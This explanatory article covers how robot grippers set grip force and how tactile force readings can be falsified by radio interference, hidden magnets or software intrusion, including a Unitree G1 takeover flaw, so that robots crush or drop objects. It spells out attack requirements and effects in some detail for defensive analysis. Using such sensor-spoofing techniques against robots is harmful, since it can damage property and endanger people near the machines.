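# How Falsified Force Readings Make Robots Crush or Drop Objects, and How to Limit the Harm

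## How does a robot decide how hard to grip?

Most robot grippers hold an object by pressing two or more fingers against its sides, so that friction carries its weight. The object slips out if the fingers press too lightly, and it dents, bruises or breaks if they press too hard. The safe grip range is the range of forces between those two failures. It is so wide for a steel bolt that almost any setting works, but it is narrow for a strawberry or a disposable cup, and the robot has to find it during the grasp. Many robots do this with tactile sensors, which sit on a finger, palm or gripper and measure contact force or pressure. The method works only while the readings are true, and *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *GhostTac* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can falsify them.

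### The least force that will hold

A finger touching an object can push into the surface, which is called normal force, or drag along it, which is called shear force. When a gripper holds a box in the air, the squeeze is normal force, and the weight of the box pulls down along the finger pads as shear.

Friction can resist forces along the surface of a gripped object only up to a limit. In the simplest model, Coulomb's law, that limit is the normal force multiplied by the friction coefficient μ, which is lower for slippery pairs of surfaces. Past the limit the object slides, which roboticists call slip. Part of the contact area usually starts to slide before the rest, so a robot that detects this early stage still has time to tighten its grip.

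For two opposed fingers, the minimum grip takes three steps to derive. Let F be the normal force from each finger, m the mass of the object and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Each finger can hold up at most μF, so the pair can hold up 2μF. The weight is mg. The object therefore stays put when

2μF ≥ mg, which gives F_min = mg/(2μ).

Doubling the mass or halving the friction coefficient μ doubles the minimum force. *Compliant Sphere Lattice Contact* (2026), a paper on simulating soft contact, uses the same formula for a simulated box with μ = 0.5 and gets a minimum of 1.09 newtons (N) per finger. One newton is roughly the weight of a 100 g object. Some papers give the formula as mg/μ instead. *DeliGrasp* (2024) does this because its F is the combined force of both fingers, so the physics is the same.

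The formula assumes that the object hangs still and level. Lifting it quickly adds load, so *DeliGrasp* replaces g with g + a, where a is the upward acceleration. At 2 m/s², the minimum grip force rises by about a fifth. An off-centre grip adds a twist that friction also has to resist, and *Perception, Control and Hardware for In-Hand Slip-Aware Object Manipulation with Parallel Grippers* (2024) computes a separate minimum force for this. Beveridge and Nayar (2026) note in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?* that a soft object spreads against the finger and that the larger contact area adds some holding strength of its own, so light, soft objects need less force than Coulomb's law predicts.

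People allow for these uncertainties by squeezing slightly harder than they need to. *Controlling grip force by maintaining a constant frictional safety margin* (Langens, 2022) puts this safety margin at 10–40% in humans and presents a simulated robot controller that aims for 30%.

### The most force the object will take

F_max, the force above which the grip does damage, has no equally simple formula and depends first on the object. *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (Han, 2026) describes a robot that searches for both limits during the grasp. It loosens its grip until the object begins to slip, then tightens until the object begins to yield or the force reaches a calculated ceiling. The resulting ranges were 0.5–1.3 N for tofu, 0.7–1.5 N for a marshmallow and 0.8–1.9 N for a blueberry.

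These are working limits for one gripper, some of them rough. Where an object didn't yield, the upper figure is the calculated ceiling, not a breaking point. The lower figures for very light objects also look too high to be friction limits. A 2.2 g marshmallow with μ = 0.5 should need about 0.02 N per finger, far below 0.7 N. Han's sensor responds poorly at very low forces, which may explain much of the gap.

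Contact area matters because pressure, which is force divided by area, is usually what harms a surface. A force of 2 N may leave no mark through a broad, soft pad but would cut through a hard edge's smaller contact area. For a single 29 g cylinder, Han's search gave limits of 2.5–7.3 N with flat finger contact and 1.0–3.7 N with point contact.

Many soft materials keep deforming under a steady load, so a grip that is harmless for a second may cause damage if held for a minute. Beveridge and Nayar add that repeated handling causes cumulative wear, and that some damage is invisible at first. In their tests, a force based on the average banana left a bruise that showed up in enhanced images a day later.

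A robot can find F_min by letting the object slip slightly and then tightening its grip, but it can't find F_max exactly without damaging something. The robot in *Gentle Grasping* (Liu, Proesmans and colleagues, 2025) therefore does not estimate the breaking force. It starts with a light grip, adds force whenever the object slips, and stays just above the slipping point. This strategy is sensible, but it needs a gripper that can apply small forces. Langens reports that strawberries are damaged at 3.5 N, while grippers on the market at the time could not go below 5 N.

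### Why a camera is often not enough

F_min depends on mass and friction, and a camera measures neither. A full carton can look exactly like an empty one. More generally, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape while its mass, friction and state of contact stay uncertain. The fingers also tend to cover the spot where slip would be visible.

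Sight gives the robot a first guess. The robot in Beveridge and Nayar's study recognises the kind of object, starts from typical properties for that kind, and corrects them by touch as the grip closes. In simulation, 89% of grasps succeeded when the robot used the class average alone, and 95% succeeded with the correction. The error bars overlap, so the improvement is suggestive at best, but the average force error also fell, from 0.70 to 0.51 N.

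A larger difference appeared in a physical experiment. In *When Does Touch Matter?*, Jiang, Dominguez and Seita (2026) trained a four-fingered robot hand to pull a chosen object out of clutter. It succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts with cameras alone, and in 24 of 25 when fingertip touch and force estimates were added. Nearly all of the gap came from the three cramped scenes, where success rose from 6 of 15 to 15 of 15, compared with 8 of 10 to 9 of 10 in the two easier scenes. The trials scored retrieval, not damage, so they are only indirect evidence about how hard to squeeze. Still, they suggest that vision can be enough for a large, exposed object that tolerates imprecise gripping, but that it becomes inadequate fairly quickly as conditions get harder.

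### How robots measure contact force

Six kinds of measurement are common:

- **Resistive** tactile sensors contain a material whose electrical resistance falls when something presses on it.
- **Capacitive** tactile sensors measure the change in stored charge as pressure deforms the layer between two electrodes.
- **Magnetic** tactile sensors hold a small magnet in a rubbery layer above magnetic-field detectors, so that pressing or dragging the layer moves the magnet and changes the field.
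- **Camera-based** tactile sensors film a soft pad from the inside, and software works out the force from the way the pad deforms.
- **Wrist force sensors** sit between the arm and the gripper and measure the total force and twist passing through that joint.
- **Motor current** gives a rough estimate of force, because a gripper motor draws more current when its fingers meet resistance.

A wrist sensor is usually much more precise than a fingertip sensor, but it can't replace one. The inward pushes of two opposed fingers cancel out before they reach the wrist, so the wrist sensor measures the object's weight but not the squeeze. Most tactile sensors measure normal force. Shear sensing is rarer, according to Xiang, Wang and Yuan (2027) in *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation*, and is found mostly in magnetic and camera-based designs. Zhang and colleagues list one magnetic sensor at about $29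 and a camera-based one at $510.

All tactile sensors measure force indirectly, by detecting how a soft layer deforms and using electronics and software to convert that into a force. In the resistive grids that Wang and colleagues describe, pressure changes a resistance. A circuit converts the change into a small voltage, an amplifier increases the voltage, a converter turns it into a number, and a small processor calculates the force.

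Each stage can add error even when nobody interferes. Han's calibrated resistive sensor was off by up to about 0.5 N during a firm grip and by about 1 N when the force changed quickly. The safe range of grip force for tofu on the same system was 0.8 N wide.

### Measure, compare, adjust

The simplest way to use a gripper is to apply the same force to every object. Beveridge and Nayar simulated this with a constant 3 N per finger. Almost every object stayed in the grip, but the excess force averaged about 2 N. Their touch-guided controller cut the excess to about 0.2 N but failed more often, with a success rate of 95%.

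Touch-guided grippers use closed-loop force control, which keeps adjusting the grip according to the measured force. In each cycle, the sensor measures the force, the controller compares it with a target or a permitted range, and the motor moves the fingers slightly in or out. The cycle repeats 25 times a second in *LeTac-MPC* (2024), a touch-driven grasping system, and 100 times a second in Han's system.

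Zhang and colleagues adapted their controller from *LeTac-MPC* and used it to move a small paper box. The gripper closes until the measured normal force reaches 1.3 N. The controller then checks five consecutive readings over about a tenth of a second, and the arm moves off if all five are between 1.3 and 2 N. The gripper tightens if the measured force is below that range, holds still if it is within the range, and loosens if it is above. In 20 trials without interference, the robot moved the box every time and never damaged it.

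Suppose a robot using those thresholds grips a 100 g box that has a friction coefficient of 0.5 and starts to crush at 2.2 N. Then F_min = 0.1 × 9.81 / (2 × 0.5), or about 0.98 N per finger. The two control thresholds come from Zhang and colleagues, but the mass, friction coefficient and damage force are illustrative.

| Force per finger | Meaning for the example box |
|---|---|
| 0.98 N | F_min: below this the box slips |
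| 1.3 N | The controller stops closing |
| 2.0 N | Above this the controller loosens |
| 2.2 N | F_max: above this the box suffers damage |

The controller stops tightening at about a third above the minimum force, within the margin that people use. The upper margin is smaller, as the controller loosens its grip only 0.2 N below the force that crushes the box. It makes all these comparisons using the force that the sensor reports.

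### A plastic cup

A disposable plastic cup is harder to grip than the box. In *TactileReflex*, Feng, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked with cups that weigh 3.5–5 g and have walls 0.3–0.5 mm thick. Their controller reads two camera-based fingertip sensors about 12 times a second. It tightens the grip when the cup slips and loosens it when the load gets lighter or contact becomes too strong.

They ran the full controller and three cut-down versions five times each to find out whether all three rules were necessary. In each run, the robot lifted a cup while it was pulled, pressed and pushed.

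No version dropped a cup. The full controller left all five cups undamaged, while two of the three cut-down versions damaged every cup and the other left one undamaged. With only the slip rule, the gripper tightened after each disturbance and never loosened, until it reached its maximum effort and the cup buckled permanently. Five runs per version is a small sample, but the difference is large. The study cannot give the width of the safe range in newtons because its contact signal measures image change, not calibrated force.

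Pouring is harder still, since the load moves while the robot works. By the friction formula, adding 90 ml of water to a 5 g cup with walls no more than half a millimetre thick raises its F_min about nineteenfold, and emptying the cup brings it back down. Feng and colleagues had the robot pour with the controller running and again with the grip frozen at the setting the controller had settled on while holding the same cup still, just before the arm began to move. The robot succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with the controller running and in none with the grip frozen. The frozen gripper never dropped the cup, but the cup slid and tilted between the fingers until its mouth no longer faced the target.

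## How can an attacker falsify a force reading?

A gripper's controller acts on the reported force, so an attacker who changes that number can change the grip. An attacker can make the sensor report a false force by interfering with the sensor, its signal or its data, which is called sensor spoofing. The resulting error, called the bias (b), is the reported force minus the true force. If the fingers press with 1.5 N and the sensor reports 1.1 N, b is −0.4 N and the sensor under-reads. If it reports 1.9 N, b is +0.4 N and the sensor over-reads.

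An attacker can bias a force reading with radio signals, with a magnet or by breaking into the robot's software. The radio method dates back to at least 2013, when *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) showed that radio signals could put false sound into microphones and make implantable heart devices withhold pacing or trigger shocks. The attack reached the heart devices from 1–2 m away in open air but only from about 5 cm in a salt-water bath that imitated the body, according to USSLab's *Ghost Talk* page. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) noted in a survey that researchers had openly carried out such attacks only in laboratories, and the 2026 tactile studies were also done in laboratories.

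### Radio signals

When a radio wave passes through a loop of wire, its changing magnetic field induces an unwanted voltage called electromagnetic interference (EMI). Many tactile sensors are vulnerable to EMI because their grid of electrodes can act as an antenna and their genuine signals are weak. Wang and colleagues looked for the weak points by aiming radio signals at four parts of a sensor in turn, covering the other three with foil. The signals got in through the sensing grid, where they shifted the force reading, and through the data cable, where they corrupted the data.

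The induced voltage swings up and down far faster than any touch and averages zero, so the sensor's filters would remove it if it reached them unchanged. But it first passes through an amplifier, whose transistors respond unevenly to rises and falls in voltage. At room temperature, raising a transistor's input by 10 millivolts (mV) increases the current by about 47%, while lowering it by 10 mV reduces the current by only about 32%. A voltage that swings equally in both directions therefore raises the average current.

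The size of this effect comes from the second-order term in the transistor's response. For a small added voltage v, the current is approximately

I ≈ I₀ + I′v + ½I″v²,

where I₀ is the current without interference, and I′ and I″ are the slope and curvature of the response. Let v be an oscillation of amplitude A, so that v = A cos(ωt). The term I′v averages to zero. The square does not, because

v² = A²/2 + (A²/2) cos(2ωt),

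and A²/2 is constant. The steady change in current is therefore

ΔI = ¼I″A² = I₀A²/(4V_T²).

V_T is the thermal voltage, about 26 mV at room temperature. An oscillation of 5 mV raises the average current by about 0.9%, and one of 10 mV raises it by about 3.7%. The offset and the signal's power both grow with the square of the amplitude, so the offset is proportional to the received power. Far from the transmitter, that power falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the attacker's distance cuts the offset to a quarter.

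The later stages of the amplifier are too slow to follow the oscillation, but they amplify the steady offset along with the genuine signal. Filters that remove fast signals let the offset through, and no filter based on frequency can separate it from real touch, because a finger holding an object also produces a steady voltage.

Wang and colleagues checked this part of the explanation by feeding oscillations through a wire into a single transistor, so they knew how the signal got in. They measured a steady offset of +0.13 volts at one frequency and −0.27 volts at another.

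### Why the bias can go either way

The formula for ΔI always gives an increase, so it can't explain the negative offset. Wang and colleagues attribute the change of sign to the rest of the circuit, whose stray capacitance and inductance shift the timing of the current relative to the voltage. In their model the offset in the output voltage is proportional to

−P cos(2φ),

where P is the received power and φ is the phase shift at the attacker's chosen frequency. Near the circuit's resonance, φ is close to zero, the cosine is close to 1 and the offset is negative. Far from resonance, φ approaches 90° in either direction, the cosine approaches −1 and the offset is positive. It vanishes at 45°.

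The cosine factor is a modelling choice that balances two competing effects, and it doesn't follow from the transistor equation. The change of sign is much better established, because all 15 sensors that Wang and colleagues tested over-read at some frequencies and under-read at others. The two errors often differed greatly in size. One grid over-read by at most 6 g per sensing point but under-read by up to 345 g (about 3.4 N). An attacker who can make a sensor under-read badly may therefore be able to make it over-read only slightly.

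### Choosing where the false contact appears

Many tactile sensors have dozens of sensing points arranged in a grid. To reduce wiring, the sensor energises one row at a time and reads all the columns together, rather than giving each point its own circuit. It identifies the row by when the signal arrives, so an attacker can choose where a false force appears by timing a false signal.

Suppose a grid has ten rows and takes 10 milliseconds to scan, so each row is read for 1 millisecond. A burst of interference from 3 to 4 milliseconds into the scan affects only row 4. If the burst recurs at the same point in every scan, the false contact stays in row 4. A longer burst spreads the false contact over neighbouring rows. If the bursts repeat slightly faster or slower than the scan, the false contact drifts from row to row, much as the pressure pattern of a sliding object would.

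The sensor reads all the columns in a live row together, so a burst tends to affect the entire row. The attacker can move the false contact along one axis of the grid but can't reliably place it at a single point, unless the columns pick up the signal differently.

To hit a chosen row, an attacker must also know when each scan starts. Wang and colleagues inferred this from the faint radio emissions the sensor gives off as it scans. Without that information, an attacker can still hold a false contact in one place, but can't choose the place. An attacker doesn't need such precision to make the overall force reading too high or too low.

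### Denial of service

Interference can also cause a denial of service, in which the sensor stops giving usable readings. Wang and colleagues did this to 13 of their 15 sensors and traced it to two different failures.

On a separate sensor module, the interference garbled the messages on the data cable until the receiving software could no longer interpret them. Restarting the software restored the readings. On a commercial robot hand, the reported force jumped to 65,535 g, the largest number that 16 bits can hold, and then dropped to zero. It stayed at zero after the interference stopped, even when the software was restarted. Restarting the hardware brought the sensor back, so Wang and colleagues concluded that a protective circuit had shut the sensor off.

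Denial of service takes less precision than a controlled bias because the attacker doesn't have to control the size or position of the error, but it isn't necessarily less dangerous. If the dead sensor outputs zero, its reading is the same as when the finger touches nothing, and a controller that can't tell the two apart may keep closing the gripper.

### What the radio method demands

The attacker doesn't have to touch the robot or the object, but does have to find out in advance which frequencies work. These depend on the sensor's wiring and surrounding circuits, so Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker buys an identical device and tests it beforehand. Because the frequencies differ between sensors, the attacker can also choose one that disturbs a single sensor on a robot's hand while barely affecting the others.

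The attacker or a transmitter also has to be near the robot during the grasp. Denial of service worked from up to 40 cm away, and Wang and colleagues used longer-range hardware to make a robot squeeze a bottle from 3 m away. The squeezing attack also worked through a window, a wooden door and a wall. Aim mattered surprisingly little, but the researchers expect fast hand movements to weaken the effect.

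The researchers suggest that a passer-by could carry the equipment in a bag, or someone could hide it under a table and trigger it remotely. Both seem feasible at these distances, though the researchers acknowledge that more compact hardware would be easier to carry and conceal.

The evidence is strongest for resistive sensors, which made up 14 of the 15; the other was capacitive. Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026), in *Phantom Force*, extended the radio method to a magnetic fingertip sensor, but from less than 1 cm away. The reported force averaged 9.2 times the true force, with a standard deviation of 8.9. The disturbance was severe, but the wide spread suggests that they had little control over its size. They only simulated the effect on a robot's grip.

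### Magnets

A magnetic tactile sensor tracks its embedded magnet by field strength, which for any small magnet falls with the cube of the distance r:

B ∝ 1/r³.

Because the field weakens so steeply with distance, the sensor can detect small movements. If the embedded magnet is 4 mm from a detector, moving it 0.1 mm closer strengthens the field by about 8%. But a detector measures only the total field, so a single measurement can't separate the embedded magnet's contribution from that of any other source.

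Manufacturers have a good answer to ordinary stray fields. They place several detectors close together and subtract neighbouring readings. For two detectors, the difference is

B₁ − B₂ = (E₁ − E₂) + (X₁ − X₂),

where E is the field of the embedded magnet and X is the field from everything else. The Earth's field is practically identical at both detectors, so it cancels. The embedded magnet is so close that its field differs between them, so its signal survives.

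The subtraction works only if the outside field is nearly uniform across the detectors. Suppose two detectors sit 2 mm apart, in line with an outside magnet. If the magnet is 200 mm from the nearer detector, its field is only about 3% weaker at the farther one, and subtraction removes nearly all of it. If the magnet is 4 mm away, its field is 70% weaker at the farther detector, so subtraction leaves most of it. The field at the nearer detector is also 125,000 times as strong as it was with the magnet at 200 mm. The sensor's software cannot distinguish the remaining outside field from the sensor's own signal, so it converts it into a force.

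Zhang and colleagues tested this by holding everyday electronics and a small magnet 10 mm from commercial sensors. The magnet gave a palm sensor made by PaXini a steady false reading of 1.53 N. None of the electronics had a lasting effect on that sensor, even though the earbuds had a stronger field than the magnet. This fits the explanation that the shape of the field matters more than its strength. A competing sensor from XELA gave persistent false readings even near ordinary electronics, so the protection varies between products.

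At closer range, one thin magnet added about 4.2 N of false normal force and no more than 0.7 N in the other directions. That is over three times the 1.3 N at which the controller in Zhang and colleagues' box-gripping test stops closing. Turning the magnet over reverses the false force, so the attacker can make the sensor read too high or too low. In some positions, the magnet produces mainly false shear force instead.

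### What the magnetic method demands

The attacker needs a few moments with the object or its packaging, but no access to the robot. Paper and plastic don't block magnetic fields, so an ordinary-looking label can hide the magnet. The magnet needs no power and has no effect until a magnetic sensor comes close. By then, the attacker can be far away.

Producing a predictable error is harder because the attacker has to know the sensor model, and different models respond differently to the same magnet. Zhang and colleagues modelled a sensor's response from 882 measurements, with an average error below 0.09 N. They used a sensor of the same type as the target's, so they didn't need the target robot. The attacker also has to predict where the finger will touch the object, although their tags still worked when this prediction was off by several millimetres.

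An attacker who can put a magnetic tag on a fragile parcel could also break the contents directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary sabotage is easier to notice, whereas the magnet stays hidden until the robot causes the damage. This helps an attacker who wants to disrupt a warehouse or discredit a robot, but it matters much less to one who only wants to destroy the object. The method also works only on magnetic sensors, and each tag affects only the object that carries it.

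### Software

A force reading passes through a processor and a data link before it reaches the controller. An intruder who takes over the robot's computer may be able to replace the reading on the way, change the controller's thresholds, or command the gripper directly. These attacks work with any type of tactile sensor.

The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that costs about $20,000, shows how an attacker might get into a robot's systems. On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, a technical write-up of two ways to take full control of the G1's movement computer. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) points out that both require the attacker to be nearby. One method works through a cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi and exploits poor checks on files uploaded to the robot's chatbot.

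The other starts over Bluetooth. The robot accepted opening messages from any nearby device without pairing, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). It replied with an encrypted key that only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt, but the service would do so for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. The key gave Laflamme access to the Wi-Fi setup functions, where a programming error let him run commands with full privileges.

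In its entry for this flaw, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), Spain's national cyber security agency, INCIBE, describes the attack as needing no pairing or credentials. That is slightly misleading about the version Laflamme demonstrated, which depended on a free Unitree account as well as the cloud service's mistake.

Unitree added the missing ownership check before Laflamme published. The check blocks the route he demonstrated but does not stop an attacker who already has the key or an account linked to the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a September firmware update also blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not verified this.

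Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could tamper with the robot's perception and movement and disable its collision detection. An intruder with the access Laflamme gained could probably also falsify touch readings, but this is an inference, and these accounts don't say he demonstrated it. He did show that one compromised G1 could attack another, in a test with two robots in the same room.

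The flaws described in *UniBLEed* are separate from UniPwn, an earlier Bluetooth takeover that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists four affected models, including the G1.

### When spoofing offers more than intrusion

| | Radio signals | Magnet | Software intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No contact with robot or object | Brief access to the object or packaging | A connection to the robot |
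| Knowledge | Sensor model and how it responds to radio | Sensor model and likely point of contact | A usable software flaw or stolen credentials |
| Proximity | Up to 3 m in tests, during the grasp | Only while placing the magnet | Nearby for the G1 flaws, but possibly remote for others |

An intruder who fully controls a robot has little reason to use radio signals or magnets, because software can set the grip more precisely, repeat the attack at will and switch off checks that might expose a false reading. Suitable software flaws also seem fairly common. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a database of publicly disclosed flaws that the Robotic Hacking Community launched in December 2026. Of its 255 robot-specific entries, 167 allowed an attack over a network without a login, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. These counts don't show how many robots in use are vulnerable, but they suggest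 that many attackers would find software easier.

Spoofing is more useful against a robot that has no network connection or whose software is well protected. Encryption and digital signatures can show that a reading came from the right sensor and arrived unchanged, but they don't stop spoofing, because a magnet or a radio-induced offset makes the reading false before that protection begins.

The weakness is also harder to repair. Unitree fixed the cloud part of the Bluetooth attack within about two months of Laflamme's report, without owners having to change anything on their robots. A software update can make a robot rely less on its touch readings, but it can't shield an amplifier or stop a magnetic detector from responding to a nearby magnet.

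Finally, spoofing may be harder to recognise afterwards than an intrusion, which may leave altered files or unusual network connections. After spoofing, the robot's log could show that the controller responded correctly to the readings it received, so an investigator might blame a faulty sensor or a poor grasp. Someone may find a magnet because it stays on the object, but a radio signal leaves no object behind unless the attacker abandons the transmitter.

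Spoofing therefore adds most to the risk for robots with good software security that strangers can approach, or that handle objects strangers have touched.

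## How does a false reading turn into a crushed or dropped object?

When a reading is wrong, a force-holding controller still brings the reported force to its target, so the actual grip force is off by the full error.

### The force that remains

The reported force is the true force plus the bias b. A controller that stops closing at a reported force T therefore leaves

true force = T − b.

An over-reading weakens the grip and an under-reading strengthens it. Either causes harm once it pushes the true force out of the safe range:

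drop: b > T − F_min

damage: −b > F_max − T.

For the example box, T is 1.3 N, F_min is 0.98 N and F_max is 2.2 N.

| Bias b | True force when the fingers stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 N | 0.3 N | The box falls |
| +0.32 N | 0.98 N | The box is about to slip |
| 0 | 1.3 N | The grip holds |
| −0.9 N | 2.2 N | The box is about to crush |
| −1.0 N | 2.3 N | The gripper crushes the box |

Crushing this box takes almost three times as large an error as dropping it, because the target is near the bottom of the safe range. Raising the target would increase the margin against dropping but reduce the margin against crushing by the same amount, since the two always add up to F_max − F_min, here 1.22 N. The best compromise is the midpoint, 1.59 N, where the box can withstand a bias of up to 0.61 N in either direction. For the tofu in Han's measurements, the same calculation gives 0.4 N, which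 is less than the error Han's sensor sometimes made without any interference.

If the bias b is larger than the target T, the formula gives a negative force, so the reading reaches the target before the fingers touch anything. A magnet on the box can cause this because its field strengthens as the finger approaches. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the reading reached the threshold about half a second before the fingers would normally have met the box. With a large under-reading, the sensor instead misses light contact. For example, with a bias of −1 N, a sensor that can't report negative forces shows zero until the fingers press with 1 N, which is already enough to hold the box.

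The effect of a bias also depends on when it starts. The table assumes that the bias is present while the gripper closes, but a radio signal can start after the grip has settled. Zhang and colleagues' controller loosens the grip only while the reading exceeds 2 N. If a bias of +1 N begins when the true force is 1.3 N, the reading jumps to 2.3 N and the gripper loosens until the true force is 1.0 N, which is just enough to hold the box. Once the grip has settled, the gripper drops the box only if the bias exceeds 1.02 N.

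The gap between the two thresholds gives no such protection against an under-reading that starts after the robot has gripped the box. A bias of −1 N cuts the reading to 0.3 N, and the gripper tightens until the true force is 2.3 N, just as it would have if the bias had been present from the start. Once the robot is holding this box, crushing it therefore takes slightly less bias than dropping it. The controller corrects the grip when the interference stops, but by then the box may already be crushed or dropped.

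These figures also assume that the controller relies on one reading. Two opposed fingers press equally hard on an object at rest, so their sensors should give the same reading. If an attacker biases only one sensor, averaging the two readings halves the error. Using the lower reading eliminates the error when the biased sensor reads too high but keeps all of it when that sensor reads too low, and using the higher reading does the reverse.

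### When the error isn't a fixed shift

A sensor stuck at zero is worse than one with a fixed bias, because the reading never reaches the target force, however hard the gripper squeezes. The controller keeps tightening the grip until the motor reaches its limit or a separate force cap stops it. For the grippers that Langens described, even the minimum of 5 N would crush the example box.

The commercial robot hand that Wang and colleagues disabled would probably have failed in a more complicated way. Its reading jumped to the maximum and then stuck at zero, so a controller trying to hold a steady force would open the fingers during the jump and close them afterwards. Whether the object fell or broke would depend on how far the fingers opened before the reading dropped to zero. This sequence is an inference, because the grasping trials used shifted readings rather than dead sensors.

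Kong and colleagues simulated a similar failure, in which a robot held an object with about 35 N of force while the reported force suddenly dropped to almost zero. They argue that a closed-loop controller would typically respond by tightening the grip, possibly crushing the object. That is likely, but the true force in their simulation stayed at 35 N throughout, so they showed the false reading without showing the grip tighten or the object get crushed.

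A reading can also freeze, for example if the software keeps using the last good value after interference garbles the data on the cable. For the example controller, a value frozen below 1.3 N has the same effect as a reading of zero. A value frozen above 2 N makes the gripper open until the object falls. If the value freezes between the two, the gripper holds still, which is harmless until the load changes.

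Interference might instead multiply the reading. If the reported force is k times the true force, the fingers stop at a true force of T/k. The gripper drops the example box if k is above about 1.33 (1.3/0.98) and crushes it if k is below about 0.59 (1.3/2.2). If the average ratio of 9.2 that Kong and colleagues measured acted as a multiplier, the grip force would be only 0.14 N.

A multiplied reading is still correct when nothing touches the finger, so checking the sensor with the gripper open would not reveal the multiplication. Multiplying the reading affects light and firm grips in the same proportion, but a fixed shift of 1 N ruins a grip of 1.3 N and barely changes one of 30 N.

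Finally, false readings can change the force a robot aims for. Some robots identify a material by sliding a finger across it, then choose a grip to suit. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80 recordings of four materials, and their interference made it misidentify all four. They didn't connect the classifier to a gripper, but a robot that mistook a soft material for a hard one could choose the wrong force and then apply it accurately.

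### False shear and false slip

A controller that measures shear can use it to set its grip force. The minimum normal force is the shear divided by the friction coefficient. Each finger on the example box carries 0.49 N of shear. Dividing that by a friction coefficient of 0.5 and adding a margin of one third gives a target of 1.3 N, as before.

If interference adds 0.5 N to the shear reading, the target rises to about 2.6 N and the gripper crushes the box. Over-reading normal force has the opposite effect and loosens the grip. If the shear reading is too low by a little over 0.12 N, the gripper drops the box, which fits Zhang and colleagues' warning that false shear can cause a loose grip.

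One source of interference can disturb both normal and shear force readings. Kong and colleagues' signal enlarged the reported force and rotated it by about 65°. If a purely normal force is rotated that far, most of it appears as shear. The same signal could therefore loosen one robot's grip and tighten another's.

Slip detection adds a further route to harm. Wang and colleagues built a detector that tracks the centre of pressure, which is the average position of the contact, weighted by force:

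centre = Σ(position × force) / Σ(force).

If the centre keeps moving in one direction, the detector reports slip. If it stays still, the detector reports a secure grip.

Suppose the real contact is 1.3 N, centred on row 5 of the sensor's grid. A false contact of 0.5 N that drifts from row 3 to row 8 moves the calculated centre from row 4.4 to row 5.8, although the object hasn't moved. To hide a real slip, the false contact has to stay still. If the real contact slides from row 5 to row 7 while a false contact of 5 N stays on row 5, the calculated centre moves by only 0.4 rows instead of 2.

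Wang and colleagues tested a slip detector on a robot hand holding a medical bottle. Without interference, the detector correctly classified ten stable grips and ten slips. With interference, it reported a slip when the grip was stable and a stable grip when the bottle was slipping, consistently over ten repeats of each. The tests measured the detector's output but not how the hand responded.

False slip signals can do more damage than a fixed bias. A bias of −0.5 N makes a force-holding controller add 0.5 N and stop. A slip-driven controller adds force each time it detects slip, so repeated false signals can push the grip up to the motor's limit. If each signal adds 0.1 N, nine of them raise the grip on the example box from 1.3 N to the point of damage. At 25 cycles a second, that could take less than half a second. In Feng and colleagues' tests, real disturbances had the same effect on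 plastic cups when the controller could tighten its grip but not loosen it.

Hidden slip does no harm while the grip is strong enough. It becomes dangerous when the load grows, for example as a cup fills with water, and the controller misses the signal to tighten. The false contact in the example above would make this worse, because it also adds 5 N to the measured total force and could make a force-holding controller loosen its grip.

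### Arms that stop by touch

Some robots use touch to detect collisions when they can't see what is in the way. Zhang and colleagues mounted a magnetic sensor on the back of a Unitree G1's hand and moved the hand slowly towards a vase. When five consecutive readings passed a threshold between 1.5 and 2 N, the arm stopped and retraced its path. This worked in all 20 of the trials run without interference.

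As with a gripper, the arm stops when the true force equals the threshold minus the bias. When the sensor read too high, the robot retreated before it reached the vase, which disrupted the task but broke nothing. When it read too low, the arm kept pushing until the vase toppled.

An arm pushing an object from one side may topple it with much less force than it would take to break it. A 1 kg vase with a base radius of 5 cm, pushed 20 cm above the table, tips at about 2.5 N, when the push multiplied by 20 cm exceeds the weight multiplied by 5 cm. If the threshold is 1.5 N, a reading that is 1 N too low is enough for the arm to knock the vase over. The contact force disappears as the vase tips, so the reading may never reach the threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the reading returned to zero as the vase fell.

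### How touch enters a learned policy

Many newer robots use a learned policy, a neural network that chooses movements directly from sensor readings, without an explicit force target. One common kind, the vision-language-action (VLA) model, takes camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of movements. It learns mainly by imitating demonstrations.

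Many VLA models have two main parts. A large vision-language model processes the images and the instruction as tokens, which are lists of numbers, and a smaller network called the action expert generates the movements. To add touch, developers usually train an encoder, or reuse an existing one, to convert the tactile signal into tokens as well.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenViTac*, a set of touch-based tests for robots, describe five ways to connect these touch tokens to a pretrained model:

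- Add them to the image and text tokens at the start.
- Use them to adjust the image features partway through.
- Send them straight to the action expert.
- Process them in a separate tactile expert that works alongside the action expert.
- Use them at a late stage to correct partly generated movements.

*TAP-VLA* takes a different approach: *TAP-VLA* (2026) draws the touch information onto the camera images, so the model needs no new input.

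Some designs use touch readings only during contact. *AT-VLA* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate, a small network that estimates whether the robot is touching something. When the gate is open, touch readings guide the robot's movements, and the action expert updates those movements more often. When it is closed, the model works as if it had no tactile sensor. *TacCoRL* (2026) also describes a gate, which suppresses touch tokens that contain only background noise.

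A gate could increase the effect of a small false reading. A reading that is too low might keep the gate closed during a real grasp, so the policy would lose both its touch data and its faster updates. A false contact reading might open the gate when the robot is touching nothing. Both effects are predictions based on the design, not test results.

### How much do learned policies depend on touch?

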